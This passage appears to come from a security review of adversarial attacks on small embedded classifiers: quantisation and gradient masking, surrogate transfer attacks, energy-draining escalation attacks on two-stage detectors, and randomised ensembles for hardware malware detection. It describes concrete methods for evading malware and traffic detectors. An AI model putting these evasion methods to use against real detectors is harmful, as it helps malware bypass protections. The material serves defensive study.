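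Researchers call this gradient masking. An attack fails because it has no useful slope to follow, even though inputs that evade the detector still exist. The masking comes mainly from rounding the values that pass through the network. Rounding only the weights gives a slightly different network, but its output still changes smoothly with its input.

In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) found that quantisation offered no robust protection in their image tests. They also criticised an earlier claim that networks restricted to the values −1 and 1 resist evasion. The evidence for that claim came from one set of handwritten digits, and the networks rounded at random. Random rounding can mislead attacks that rely on gradients, an effect called gradient masking, which can make a weak defence look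 strong.

### Ten attacks on three small networks

Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, tested three image classifiers small enough for microcontrollers. One recognised ten kinds of object, one detected people, and one identified diseases of coffee plants. They compared a full-precision version of each with 16-bit and 8-bit versions made after training. Without an attack, the 8-bit versions were at most 0.8 percentage points less accurate.

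Four attacks queried the low-precision networks directly. ZOO estimates slopes with the formula above, and Square Attack tries random square patches and keeps those that increase the error. Boundary Attack and GeoDA use only the predicted label and search along the boundary between classes. The researchers also made evasive images for the full-precision networks and tested whether those images fooled the low-precision ones. They tested the six white-box attacks only this way, because those attacks need exact slopes.

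The table shows accuracy on the ten-object task, so low figures mean a successful attack. L2 versions of an attack limit the total size of the change, and L∞ versions limit the change to any single pixel value. PGD, the tenth attack, is not in the table because Costa and Pinto tested it over a range of strengths.

| Attack | Full precision | 8-bit, attacked directly | 8-bit, by transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
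| ZOO | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square, L2 | 47.3% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Square, L∞ | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | 11.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |
| DeepFool | 6.6% | Not tested | 78.4% |
| JSMA | 0% | Not tested | 34.0% |
| C&W, L2 | 0% | Not tested | 75.7% |
| EAD, a variant of C&W | 0% | Not tested | 68.7% |
| C&W, L∞ | 0% | Not tested | 5.6% |
| AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks | 7.1% | Not tested | 9.8% |

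ZOO had no effect when it attacked the 8-bit network directly, but the images it produced by attacking the full-precision network cut the 8-bit network's accuracy to 39.6%. The L∞ version of Square Attack shows the same pattern. Images that could fool the 8-bit network existed, but rounding prevented the direct attacks from finding them. Costa and Pinto also estimated slopes directly and found that 88% were zero in the 8-bit network, compared with 70% at full precision.

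Boundary Attack and GeoDA, which don't need scores, defeated the 8-bit network almost as completely as the original, but with larger changes to the input. Boundary Attack's total change was about seven times as large as at full precision, and GeoDA's was nearly three times. Costa and Pinto take this as evidence that inputs lie farther from the decision boundary at low precision. That may be right, but an attack that searches less efficiently would also stop at a larger change, so the result doesn't prove that smaller changes couldn't have fooled the network. On the person detector, both attacks failed at every precision, so quantisation can't explain those failures.

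### Which evasive inputs survive the conversion

Most attacks were much less effective against the 8-bit network than against the full-precision one, but AutoAttack and the L∞ version of C&W were almost as effective. The same was true of the other two networks, whose 8-bit versions had at most 9.5% accuracy under these two attacks.

A likely reason is that DeepFool's images cross the decision boundary by less than AutoAttack's. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that causes an error, so its images end up only just past the boundary, and rounding can push them back. AutoAttack includes methods that keep increasing the error within a set limit on the change, which moves images further past the boundary. The 16-bit results support this explanation. Conversion to 16 bits raised accuracy against DeepFool from 6.6% to 46.1%, even though 16-bit steps are about 256 times finer than 8-bit steps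 over the same range of values, so DeepFool's images must have been extremely close to the boundary.

Costa and Pinto also blame gradients that point in different directions at different precisions. For the object and person networks, they measured no similarity between the full-precision and low-precision gradients. This is hard to reconcile with the results for AutoAttack, which relies partly on gradients yet transferred almost perfectly.

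An attacker who reads an 8-bit model from a device can mount a similar transfer attack. They can convert every stored integer q back to s(q − z), run a white-box attack on the resulting full-precision network, and test the evasive inputs on the original model. If rounding makes some of those inputs fail, the attacker can aim for a larger margin.

Bernhard and colleagues suggest using weak transfer as a defence by combining several networks of different precision, and they describe their first results as promising. The extra copies could be small, since adding 4-bit and 2-bit copies of a 20 KB 8-bit network would take about 15 KB. But if the networks decide by a fixed vote, the group is still deterministic and an attacker can copy it as one detector. Choosing the precision at random would at least make single answers less reliable.

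### Which defences still work after quantisation

Costa and Pinto tested four defences that change the training and two that clean the input. For the training defences, they retrained the full-precision network and then converted it. The table gives results for the 8-bit object classifier under the two attacks that transferred best. The last column is the average total change C&W made to an image.

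| Defence | No attack | AutoAttack | C&W, L∞ | Change made by C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 9.8% | 5.6% | 0.26 |
| Defensive distillation | 82.6% | 65.7% | 5.0% | 0.26 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 81.8% | 73.2% | 18.0% | 0.66 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 85.6% | 8.2% | 4.0% | 0.25 |
| Sinkhorn adversarial training | 81.3% | 72.3% | 19.0% | 0.65 |

Adversarial training with PGD and its Sinkhorn variant made the C&W attack change images about two and a half times as much, and this benefit remained after conversion to 8 bits. But the attack still succeeded on more than 80% of images. Ensemble adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples made against other models, gave no protection against either attack, although its designers intended it to stop attacks from transferring between models.

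Costa and Pinto conclude that a defence that works at full precision also works after quantisation, but one that works after quantisation may not work at full precision. For example, the distilled network kept 80% accuracy at 8 bits against the L2 version of Square Attack, but only 50% at full precision. A designer who tested only the 8-bit version could mistake gradient masking for an effect of the defence.

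The training defences add no work on the device, because the finished network has the same size and runs the same calculations, but they reduce accuracy. PGD training lowered the 8-bit person detector's accuracy from 91.0% to 78.5%, although the coffee classifier lost only about one point. The larger loss would be unacceptable in a malware detector that has to keep false alarms rare.

The defences that clean the input need more computation:

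- Feature squeezing reduces the number of colours, smooths the image and compares the network's answers before and after. The device therefore runs the network twice for each input.
- Pixel Defend uses a second network to reconstruct the image before classification. This network is so large that Costa and Pinto could test it only on the smallest images, so it is a poor fit for a microcontroller.

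Both defences worked well against small changes but not large ones. A chip with hardware for signal processing or fractional arithmetic would make them more practical. However, the attacks in these tests targeted the undefended networks. An adaptive attacker would include the cleaning step when designing the attack, so the good results against small changes may not hold.

### Whether "Breaking TinyML" changes the picture

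In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry and colleagues argue that quantised networks looked secure because researchers had tested them with attacks designed for full-precision models. In their alternative, the attacker first builds a full-precision surrogate using the query-based copying described earlier. The attacker then runs a white-box attack on the surrogate, where rounding doesn't obscure the gradients, and feeds the altered images to the original quantised network.

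The table shows accuracy before and after two white-box attacks, FGSM and PGD. FGSM takes a single step along the gradient of the model's loss, and PGD takes many smaller steps. Both could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Task and attack | 8-bit | Full precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ten objects, PGD | 85.3% → 38.0% | 84.8% → 40.2% |
| Ten objects, FGSM | 85.3% → 50.0% | 84.8% → 51.1% |
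| Person detection, PGD | 86.1% → 75.7% | 86.5% → 74.4% |
| Person detection, FGSM | 86.1% → 73.4% | 86.5% → 75.5% |

Huckelberry and colleagues conclude that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware, because rival attacks beat it at full precision but not at 8 bits. The table doesn't support this, since their attack reduced accuracy by about the same amount at both precisions. The simpler explanation is that rounding weakened some of the rival attacks but had little effect on theirs, which avoids it.

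The comparison with those rivals is also uneven. Huckelberry and colleagues took the figures from Costa and Pinto instead of rerunning the attacks. PGD could change each pixel value about three times as much as the L∞ version of Square Attack could, and it lowered the 8-bit object classifier's accuracy by 47.3 points, compared with 5.2 for Square Attack. Boundary Attack lowered accuracy by 81 points.

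*Breaking TinyML* therefore narrows the earlier finding. Costa and Pinto had already shown that AutoAttack's images transferred almost perfectly to 8-bit networks, but their attacker had the full-precision original. Huckelberry and colleagues show that an attacker who sees only labels can train a good enough substitute. The attacker also makes the training queries only once, however many evasive inputs they need. The team calculates that, on its three Nucleo microcontroller boards, Square Attack would take at least 18 times as long to attack 1,000 images.

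The attack did much less damage to the person detector. Poor copies of the target probably limited it, since the surrogates in *Breaking TinyML* were only 70% to 72% accurate at detecting people, compared with about 86% for the target. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a network with only two classes has a simpler boundary, so an attacker has to change the input more to cross it. If so, malware detectors, which also choose between two classes, might be harder to evade. But when the attacker had the original network, AutoAttack reduced Costa and Pinto's 8-bit person detector to 2.2% accuracy with smaller changes.

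### Fewer than eight bits

Some designers use even fewer bits to save more space. Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, trained networks with weights of 1 to 10 bits and attacked them with white-box FGSM. On handwritten digits, fewer bits helped against strong attacks but lowered accuracy under very weak ones. At an attack strength of 0.01, where each pixel value can change by 1% of its range, precision made almost no difference.

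Their geometric model explains why low precision could help. It assumes that a network divides the space of inputs into equal regions whose edges halve in length with each extra bit. The average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is then about

1 / (2^(q + ½) · n^(3/2)),

where q is the number of bits per weight and n is the number of features. Removing one bit doubles the distance. This is a deliberately pessimistic model, and the digit networks withstood attacks much better than it predicts. Some of the measured benefit may also come from gradient masking, because FGSM relies on slopes.

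Gorsline and colleagues also trained a network to separate two interleaved spirals, a problem with only two features. Networks with 1-bit weights still classified digits with over 90% accuracy when there was no attack, but very low precision brought accuracy on the spirals close to 50%, no better than guessing. An image has hundreds of pixels that can make up for coarse weights, but a model with few features may need precise boundaries. This is a reason to be careful about using fewer than 8 bits in a small detector, though the spirals are an artificial test.

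### Pruning and distillation

Pruning makes a model smaller by removing weights or branches that contribute little. *TinyML Security*, the survey by Huckelberry and colleagues, notes that researchers know little about how compression affects robustness. The linear detector from the section on small feature sets shows one way pruning could reduce it. Suppose a detector has one weight of 1 and twenty weights of 0.05, and raises an alarm above 0.8. Malware with every feature at 1 scores 2. An attacker who can set features to 0 must change the feature with the large weight and four of the others to evade detection. If the designer prunes the twenty small weights, the malware scores 1, and the attacker needs to change only one feature.

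Coarse quantisation can have the same result. For example, if a model's largest weight is 1, storing the weights as 4-bit integers from −7 to 7 gives a step of 1/7, or about 0.14, so a weight of 0.05 rounds to zero. With 8 bits, the step is about 0.008 and the same weight stays nonzero. Designers can check a real model by counting how many features still affect the score after compression.

Pruning sometimes deletes repeated tests or connections deep inside a network instead of features, and its effect on evasion is then harder to predict. The only reliable check is to attack the pruned model itself, since results for the original may not apply to it.

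Distillation trains a small student model on the outputs of a larger teacher. Instead of a plain label, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, which the designer softens with a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(aᵢ/T) / Σ exp(aⱼ/T).

Here aᵢ is the teacher's raw score for class i. If the scores are 4 for malicious and 0 for benign, T = 1 gives probabilities of 98% and 2%, while T = 20 gives 55% and 45%.

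Defensive distillation uses a high temperature during training to make the network less sensitive to small changes. In Costa and Pinto's test, it worked against AutoAttack but not against C&W, whose changes were the same average size as on the undefended network. This suggests that distillation mostly hid the network's gradients. They tested distillation as a defence, so their results don't show whether a student distilled to save space is easier or harder to evade. A student learns to imitate its teacher's decisions, much as an attacker's surrogate imitates its target, so evasive inputs made for a public teacher model may well evade the student too.

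### What this means for malware and traffic detectors

Apart from the spirals, all the experiments above used images. The rounding rule applies to any input, but rounding probably protects malware and traffic detectors less than image detectors. Image attacks usually keep their changes too small to see, and rounding can erase such small changes. Changes to a camera's packets don't have to be invisible to people, so an attacker can make them much larger. Novo and Morla, for example, made connections last up to 100 times as long.

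The size of a quantization step depends on the range of the feature. If an 8-bit input covers packet sizes from 0 to 1,500 bytes, each step is about 5.9 bytes, and two bytes of padding can move a 60-byte packet to the next step. If another input covers totals of up to a million bytes, each step is about 3,900 bytes. Padding a connection from 600 to 1,200 bytes then doesn't change the quantized value, but the detector can't distinguish between connections smaller than about 1,960 bytes. A designer would normally avoid this by rescaling the feature, which would also make the padding visible to the detector.

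Detectors that use few features are also probably easier to copy than image networks, and an attacker with a more accurate copy should find more adversarial inputs that transfer to the original detector.

Decision trees and random forests gain little from gradient masking because their scores have no useful gradients at any precision. A small change to a feature has no effect until it crosses one of the tree's thresholds. Attacks that need only labels, such as HopSkipJump from the previous section, still work against these models. Rounding a tree's thresholds may move its boundaries slightly, but an attacker can find the new boundaries with the same attacks.

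## Sending uncertain cases to a larger detector

A designer can keep a large model at full size and run it only when necessary, instead of compressing it to fit on the device. In a two-stage detector, a small model checks every input and sends suspicious or uncertain ones to a larger model on the same device, on a gateway or on a cloud server. Al-Atat, Moothedath and Fresa (2023) call the general form of this design hierarchical inference in *The Case for Hierarchical Deep Learning Inference at the Network Edge*. They note that a device generally can't determine whether its own answer is good enough. Designers therefore usually rely on the small model's confidence to decide which inputs to send on.

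The average energy per input is

E = e₁ + q·e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are the energy the small and large models use for one input, and q is the share of inputs that escalate to the large model. Suppose the small model uses 0.1 millijoules (mJ), the large one uses 50 mJ, and 1% of inputs escalate. The average is then 0.6 mJ, about an eightieth of what the large model would use if it checked everything. If the large model runs elsewhere, e₂ is the energy needed to send the input. *Improved Decision Module Selection for Hierarchical Inference in Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2024) adds that the small model must use less energy than sending the input would, and must be able to handle most inputs alone.

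### Where the larger model runs

*Practical Hardware-Assisted Always-On Malware Detection*, by Abu-Ghazaleh, Ponomarev and Yu, proposes but does not measure a system that keeps both stages on one device. A fast detector in the processor ranks running programs by how suspicious they look. The system can then restrict the most suspicious programs or monitor them with slower, more accurate software. No data leaves the device, but the monitoring takes processor time. Khasawneh and colleagues cite a tenfold slowdown for software that tracks data. At that rate, monitoring 1% of the work would add about 9% to the total running time.

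Desktop antivirus products often send suspicious files to a server, which has the resources for full dynamic analysis. A 100 KB program takes 0.8 seconds to upload at 1 megabit per second, and the device must either delay the program until the server responds or let it run unchecked. The server also receives a copy of the owner's file. *Online Algorithms for Hierarchical Inference in Deep Learning applications at the Edge* (2023) lists energy use and unreliable wireless links as further drawbacks of remote models.

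A device could send only its feature vector, which takes 40 bytes for ten four-byte features. This is faster and more private, but it gives the large model no information that the small one lacked.

The best measurements of what a second stage adds come from image classification. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *GateDrain*, studied EdgeBoost, a public two-stage classifier. Its small model alone was 74.3% accurate, and its large model alone was 90.8% accurate. Together they reached 89.8%, with 46% of images going to the large model. The small model took 1.30 milliseconds on a Jetson Orin Nano, a board far more powerful than a microcontroller, and the large model took 27.4 milliseconds on a data-centre processor. These times exclude network delay. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, estimated that a round trip to a nearby cloud server takes about 11 milliseconds.

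### The small model limits what the large one can catch

Let b be the share of evasive inputs that the small model confidently passes as benign, and let d be the share of the remaining inputs that the large model catches. If the small model leaves all alarms to the large one, detection under attack is

D = (1 − b)·d.

If b is 80%, only 20% of evasive inputs reach the large model, so even a perfect model can't catch more than that. A model that catches 90% of the evasive inputs it receives catches 18% of the total. Raising its detection rate from 90% to 99% adds less than two percentage points to that 18%, while reducing b from 80% to 60% doubles it. *Low-Regret and Low-Complexity Learning for Hierarchical Inference* (2025) assumes that the remote model is always right, which simplifies the choice of when to escalate but doesn't remove this limit.

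A detector's confidence does not reliably show which inputs are evasive. Hong and colleagues tested early-exit networks, which have several output points and stop at the first one where confidence is high enough. They scored how early a network stopped, from 0 (never early) to 1 (almost immediately). An ordinary evasion attack cut one network's accuracy from 87% to 3% and raised this score from 0.83 to 0.93. The network gave wrong answers sooner and with high confidence, so it would have sent fewer inputs to a second stage reserved for uncertain cases.

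The malware scanners from Budapest could have the same problem. Suppose a router runs SIMBIoTA-ML and forwards only suspicious files to a gateway running PATRIoTA. SIMBIoTA-ML misses nearly all the Disguiser files that PATRIoTA would catch, so most of them might never reach the gateway. The group hasn't reported testing this combination, and SIMBIoTA-ML's random forest may have classified some of those files with low confidence, in which case the router could still forward them.

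Uploads can also reveal the small model's verdicts, so an attacker who owns the device can keep changing the malware until it no longer triggers an upload.

### Lower thresholds and random audits

A designer can set the small model to escalate at a lower score. Extra escalations use energy and bandwidth, but the owner gets an alert only if the large model also raises an alarm. If a device checks 1,000 benign files a day and escalates 10% of them, a large model with a false-positive rate of 0.1% on those files produces one false alarm every ten days. The small model can therefore use a much lower threshold than if it raised alarms by itself. However, average energy in the example rises from 0.6 to 5.1 mJ, and an attacker with a copy of the small model can still try to craft files that score below the lower threshold.

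Random audits protect against malware that scores as low as a benign program. The device sends a random share r of the inputs it judges benign to the large model, which raises detection to

D = (1 − b)·d + b·r·d.

With b = 80%, a perfect large model and a 5% audit rate, detection rises only from 20% to 24%, while average energy rises from 0.6 to about 3.1 mJ. For a file that the device scans once, that is a small gain for the added energy.

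Audits work better against malware that has to pass the detector many times. If each check has probability r of being audited, the chance of at least one audit in n independent checks is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. When a device audits 1% of connections, malware that opens 100 connections has a 63% chance of being audited at least once, and after 500 connections the chance is over 99%. Audits on some devices can also help a manufacturer protect others. If the same malicious file reaches 1,000 routers that each audit 1% of files, about ten will submit it to the server. The server can then send the file's hash to all the other routers, although some may already be infected.

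This arithmetic assumes that the attacker can't predict or prevent the audits. If the random-number generator starts from the same value on every device, anyone who bought a device could work out the schedule. Malware that controls the device could also block the uploads, so it is safer for a gateway to choose which traffic to audit. The large model must also recognise the evasive input, which is more likely if the two models use different features.

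### Forcing the device to escalate

An attacker can also do the opposite and send inputs that make the small model uncertain. If half of all inputs escalate in the energy example, the average rises to

0.1 + 0.5 × 50 = 25.1 mJ,

about 42 times the normal 0.6 mJ. A device that checks one input per second and sets aside 1,000 joules for detection would use them up in 11 hours instead of 19 days. The attacker doesn't need to get any malware past the detector.

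Attacks that force escalation can multiply escalations the most in designs that normally escalate few inputs. If a device normally escalates 1% of inputs, an attack can cause up to 100 times as many escalations. EdgeBoost already escalates 46%, so an attack can cause only about 2.2 times as many. Lower thresholds also make the attack easier because more inputs count as suspicious.

The attacker may not have to design special inputs. Gu and colleagues calculated that someone who tries eight ordinary images has a 99% chance of finding one that EdgeBoost escalates. The interference attack by Pudukotai Dinakarrao and colleagues, which made benign programs look malicious to a hardware malware detector, could also cause a two-stage system to monitor those programs with the slow software.

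### Sponge examples and early-exit networks

Earlier research attacked the running time and energy use of single neural networks. Sponge examples are inputs designed to make a network do as much work as possible. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that sponge examples often increased the energy use and running time of language models about 30-fold, and that one raised a cloud translator's response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Most of the extra work came from processing and generating more text.

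Image classifiers don't generate text, so sponge examples have less effect on them. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) explains that these inputs produce more non-zero values inside the network, which undoes the savings of hardware that skips zeros. The survey cites a later study that measured an energy increase of at most about 3% on image classifiers and couldn't reproduce the original results. Many lightweight detectors should be affected even less, because a small network that performs every multiplication, including those by zero, does nearly the same work for every input.

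Spiking neural networks are more exposed to attacks that raise energy use because they compute only when a signal arrives. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) estimates that one reusable change to the input would make a device that classifies one gesture per second use an extra 70 joules a day. That is less than a thousandth of what the ESP32 board uses in a day with its detector running. The estimate comes from multiplying operation counts by a published energy figure for Intel's Loihi chip, not from measurements on the chip.

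Early-exit networks are a closer parallel to two-stage detectors. Hong and colleagues' DeepSloth attack pushes the class probabilities at every exit towards equal values, so that no exit gives a confident prediction. They tested the attack on two image datasets, using an early-exit network split between a device and a cloud server.

| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Images sent to the cloud, normal | 5% | 67% |
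| Images sent to the cloud, under attack | 96% | 99.97% |
| Average delay, normal | 0.5 ms | 7.4 ms |
| Average delay, under attack | About 11 ms | About 11 ms |

The attack removes nearly all the savings, and the relative damage is much greater on CIFAR-10, where the device normally sends few images. These results are for a white-box attacker who computes a separate change for each image. A single change reused across images was much weaker.

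Adversarial training partly restored early stopping under attack on another network. It raised the early-stopping rating from 0.01 to between 0.32 and 0.44, compared with 0.77 for the undefended network on normal images, but lowered accuracy on normal images from 89% to about 72%.

### Recent attacks on edge hardware

In *GateDrain*, Gu and colleagues applied the same idea to EdgeBoost. Their white-box attack raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%. An attacker who could observe only whether an image went to the cloud reached 88.5%, with at most 31 observations per image. In practice, this attacker would have to infer the route from the response time, and the team didn't test that inference over a real network.

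The attack can also delay other users. The cloud model can process about 36.5 images per second. If 50 images arrive each second and 46% escalate, it receives 23. If an attacker sends half of the 50 and makes them all escalate, it receives 25 from the attacker and 11.5 from other users, which together reach its full capacity. In a simulation based on the measured processing times, the 99th-percentile delay for other users' escalated requests rose from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds. This tenfold increase depends on the server already being busy. When only 30 images arrived each second, the delay rose 1.6-fold.

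The survey by Gu and colleagues also reports measurements of an attack called SlowTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin, another powerful edge board. SlowTrack adds phantom objects to camera images, so the software has to track more objects from frame to frame. The average number of tracked objects rose from 20.5 to 1,677.7, and tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds. A traffic detector that stores an entry for each flow could slow down in a similar way if an attacker opened thousands of connections. But both attacks targeted image systems, so the figures don't show how much a malware or traffic detector would slow down.

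### Budgets and rate limits

A token bucket is a common way to limit escalations. The device starts with B tokens, gains R tokens per second up to a maximum of B, and spends one for each escalation. During any period of W seconds, the number of escalations is then at most

N = B + R·W.

A rate limit that starts with 20 tokens and adds one per minute allows at most 1,460 escalations on the first day. If each escalation uses 50 mJ, the total is at most 73 joules, however many uncertain inputs the attacker sends.

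A two-stage detector saves energy by limiting the number of inputs that reach the large model. Limiting the number of alarms it reports doesn't save energy, because the large model has already run by then. The survey describes an object detector with a similar problem, which capped the number of results it reported only after doing most of the work.

A server can also set a separate limit for each source, but an attacker can pretend to be many sources. *GateDrain* simulated 25 attackers posing as 250. Again, 99% of escalated requests stayed within the delays below, not counting rejected requests, for which the system uses the small model's answer. Authenticated users are those whose identity the server has verified.

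| Defence | Delay, authenticated users | Delay, all legitimate users | Legitimate unauthenticated requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Limit per source | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority for authenticated users | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Limit per source, reserved capacity and priority | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| All of these plus an overall limit on unauthenticated users | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

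Only the overall limit kept delays short for all accepted requests, but it rejected more than half of the legitimate unauthenticated requests. Gu and colleagues estimate that average accuracy for legitimate users would fall from 89.7% to 85.5%. Authentication also offers less protection for consumer products, because an attacker who buys a camera also gets its valid credentials. The simulation excludes such attackers.

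An attacker can use up the budget with harmless inputs that the small model is uncertain about, then send malware that it would normally have escalated. If the device accepts the small model's answer when no tokens remain, the malware gets through. If the device blocks every uncertain input, the attacker can stop legitimate programs or connections. Designers could reserve some tokens for the most suspicious inputs and some for random audits, so that a flood of mildly suspicious inputs can't use up the whole budget.

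*Securing AI Systems* (2025) recommends stopping a computation when it exceeds an energy or time limit and returning an error. This protects the battery, but the device must still either allow or block the input that caused the error.

Other defences try to prevent the extra work. In a 2025 study described in the survey, Wang and colleagues trained an object detector to resist slowdown attacks, raising its speed under attack on a Jetson Orin NX from 13 to 43 frames per second. Cleaning the input was less successful in *GateDrain*. The best of 12 methods, strong JPEG compression, reduced escalation under attack from 99.9% to 85.6%, but adaptive attacks raised it to at least 99.8% for every method. The strongest cleaning methods also lowered the small model's accuracy on normal images by up to 6.1 percentage points and increased escalation of those images by up to 7.5 points, so they used more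 of the large model's time even without an attack.

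## Switching at random between detectors

Random audits make a two-stage detector less predictable, but its small model still produces the same output for the same input. A designer can make that output unpredictable too by storing several small detectors, called base detectors, and picking one at random for each decision. Khasawneh and colleagues turned to this approach when retraining failed to stop evasive malware, and named their design RHMD, for resilient hardware malware detector.

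### How switching differs from voting

The largest version of RHMD has six base detectors. Each uses one of three kinds of feature (instruction frequencies, distances between memory addresses, or processor events) and one of two window lengths, 10,000 or 5,000 instructions. For each decision, the system picks one of the six with equal probability.

A majority vote is deterministic. If two of three detectors classify a window as malicious, the result is always malicious. With random switching, the result is malicious two times out of three, and no surrogate can predict every answer correctly. A vote is usually more accurate, but the device has to run all three detectors, while a switching system runs only one.

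In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) call voting ensembles static for this reason. They class random switching as a moving target defence, which changes its configuration over time to make reconnaissance harder.

### How well an attacker can copy a switching detector

Let eᵢ be the error rate of base detector i, pᵢ the probability of picking it, and Δᵢⱼ the share of inputs on which detectors i and j disagree. Khasawneh and colleagues use a theorem by Vorobeychik and Li to bound e*, the share of answers that the attacker's best surrogate still predicts wrongly:

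minᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼΔᵢⱼ ≤ e* ≤ 2 maxᵢ eᵢ.

The lower bound is the error of a surrogate that copies one base detector perfectly. This surrogate is wrong whenever the system picks a different detector that disagrees with the copied one. The upper bound holds because two detectors can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the fraction of inputs on which they disagree is at most twice the largest error rate.

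The paper's example has two detectors with error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, each picked half the time, and gives a range of 0.15 to 0.4 for e*. A surrogate can match both detectors where they agree and is wrong half the time where they disagree, so e* is half the rate at which they disagree. If the two never err on the same input, they disagree on 30% of inputs and e* is 0.15, the paper's lower figure. If the better detector errs only where the other does too, they disagree on 10% and e* is 0.05. So e* must lie between 0.05 and 0.15, and the paper's upper figure of 0.4 is impossible.

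With three or more detectors, an attacker can sometimes do better than the lower bound by predicting the most common answer. If three detectors each err on a separate 10% of inputs, a copy of one of them mispredicts the defender's answer 13.3% of the time, while a surrogate that predicts the majority answer does so only 10% of the time. Khasawneh and colleagues argue that a surrogate more complex than the base detectors would need exponentially more samples. This seems to overstate the attacker's difficulty. Three linear rules take three times as many bits to describe as one, and the number of answers the attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the bits. Finding the best surrogate may take far more computation, however.

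The detector's error rate also limits how much switching can confuse an attacker. A surrogate that always classified programs correctly would mispredict the detector exactly as often as the detector is wrong. The designer can therefore raise this surrogate's copying error only by letting the detector make more mistakes. In the example, the system's error rate is 0.15, which is also the highest possible value of e*.

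### What RHMD achieved and what it cost

The attacker in the RHMD experiments trained surrogates on each kind of feature and on all of them together. Copying became harder with each detector added to the pool, and with six detectors the error was about 25%. The same team had copied a single linear detector with less than 1% error.

The researchers then used these surrogates to add up to ten instructions at each injection point in the malware. The modified malware could no longer evade detection reliably, and pools with more varied detectors caught more of it, but RHMD still missed some. *Stochastic-HMDs*, by Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh, reports that its defence, which adds noise to one detector, caught more than 53% of the evasive malware that the six-detector RHMD missed. The three had an interest in a favourable comparison, but one of them was also the lead researcher on RHMD.

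Switching at random lowers accuracy on ordinary programs. When every detector is equally likely to be chosen, RHMD's accuracy is the average across the pool, so the loss is the gap between that average and the best detector's accuracy. For the pair above, the loss is five percentage points. Khasawneh and colleagues recommend simple, fairly inaccurate detectors that disagree often, and they recover accuracy by averaging the decisions over several windows.

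That averaging removes much of the randomness. If the system picks a detector independently for each window, the share of malicious verdicts varies between runs by about five percentage points over 100 windows and by half a point over 10,000 windows, or about one second of running time in the earlier example. An attacker who sees only the final alarm therefore faces something close to a fixed vote among the detectors. If the alarm needs half the verdicts to be malicious, malware that evades four of the six detectors will nearly always pass. The 25% copying error applies to single windows, and the paper does not report how well an attacker could copy the averaged verdict.

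The team added three detectors, one for each kind of feature, to an open-source processor design and tested it on a reprogrammable chip. The detectors increased the area by only 1.72% and the power by 0.78%. Detectors that use the same kind of feature but different window lengths can share most of their circuits, because only the weights differ. The detection results again come from desktop programs.

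### Malware that every base detector accepts

An attacker doesn't need to predict which detector the system will pick if the malware evades all of them. Khasawneh and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping decision boundaries. Some inputs lie on the benign side of only one boundary, and a smaller set lies on the benign side of both, so malware in that set evades either detector. Adding more varied detectors shrinks this set but doesn't necessarily empty it.

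The team confirmed that an attacker who knows the base detectors can defeat RHMD by evading each in turn, and excluded this attacker from its threat model. That exclusion matters a lot on an IoT device, because anyone who reads the firmware gets all of the detectors. An attacker without the firmware can submit the same input repeatedly to learn how often it sets off an alarm.

Evading more detectors slows the malware down more. If evading one detector takes 10% more running time, evading six separately would take roughly 60% more. Detectors that use the same features with different window lengths probably have similar weights, so the same added instructions might evade both, reducing the slowdown to nearer 30%. *Efficient Hardware Malware Detectors That are Resilient to Adversarial Evasion* (Islam, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) describes a later attack that injects instructions using timer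 interrupts. According to a summary by Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues, this slows the malware over 80% less than adding instructions to every basic block. At that rate, the 60% slowdown might fall to about 12%.

In *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks*, Kuruvila, Kundu and Basu (2020) describe a system that picks at random from a pool of classifiers trained on different sets of performance counters. The defence relies on the attacker being unable to guess the pool. It suits processors that can read only four counters at a time, because the system can read a different four in the next period. They calculate that, on a processor with 20 counters, an attacker would have about a 10⁻¹⁸⁶⁴ chance of guessing the exact combination of counters and classifiers.

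The calculation greatly overstates the protection, because malware can evade a classifier even if the attacker doesn't know which counters the classifier uses. In their tests, switching restored accuracy under attack to as much as 99.4% of its original level, and they report that it also withstood stronger versions of the attack. But the original attack targeted only four event counts, so classifiers that used other counters may have been less affected. The two detectors they attacked were only about 76% accurate before the attack.

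### Attacks on randomised ensembles

A randomised ensemble is a group of models from which the system picks one at random for each input. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that earlier researchers had used too weak an attack in the tests behind their report that a random pair of image networks resisted attack much better than one network.

The earlier attack adjusts the image to increase the models' average loss, which measures how wrong their answers are. For linear models, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that this is the same as attacking an average model that may not be in the ensemble. If one small change would fool model A and a different one would fool model B, either change would make the ensemble fail half the time. But the earlier attack may move the image in a direction between the two and fool neither model, which makes the ensemble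 look secure.

Their own attack, ARC, works through the models one by one. For each model, it estimates the nearest decision boundary and computes a change to the input that would cross it. ARC keeps the change only if it doesn't raise the ensemble's average accuracy. The attacker knows every model and how often the system picks each one, but not which one it will pick next.

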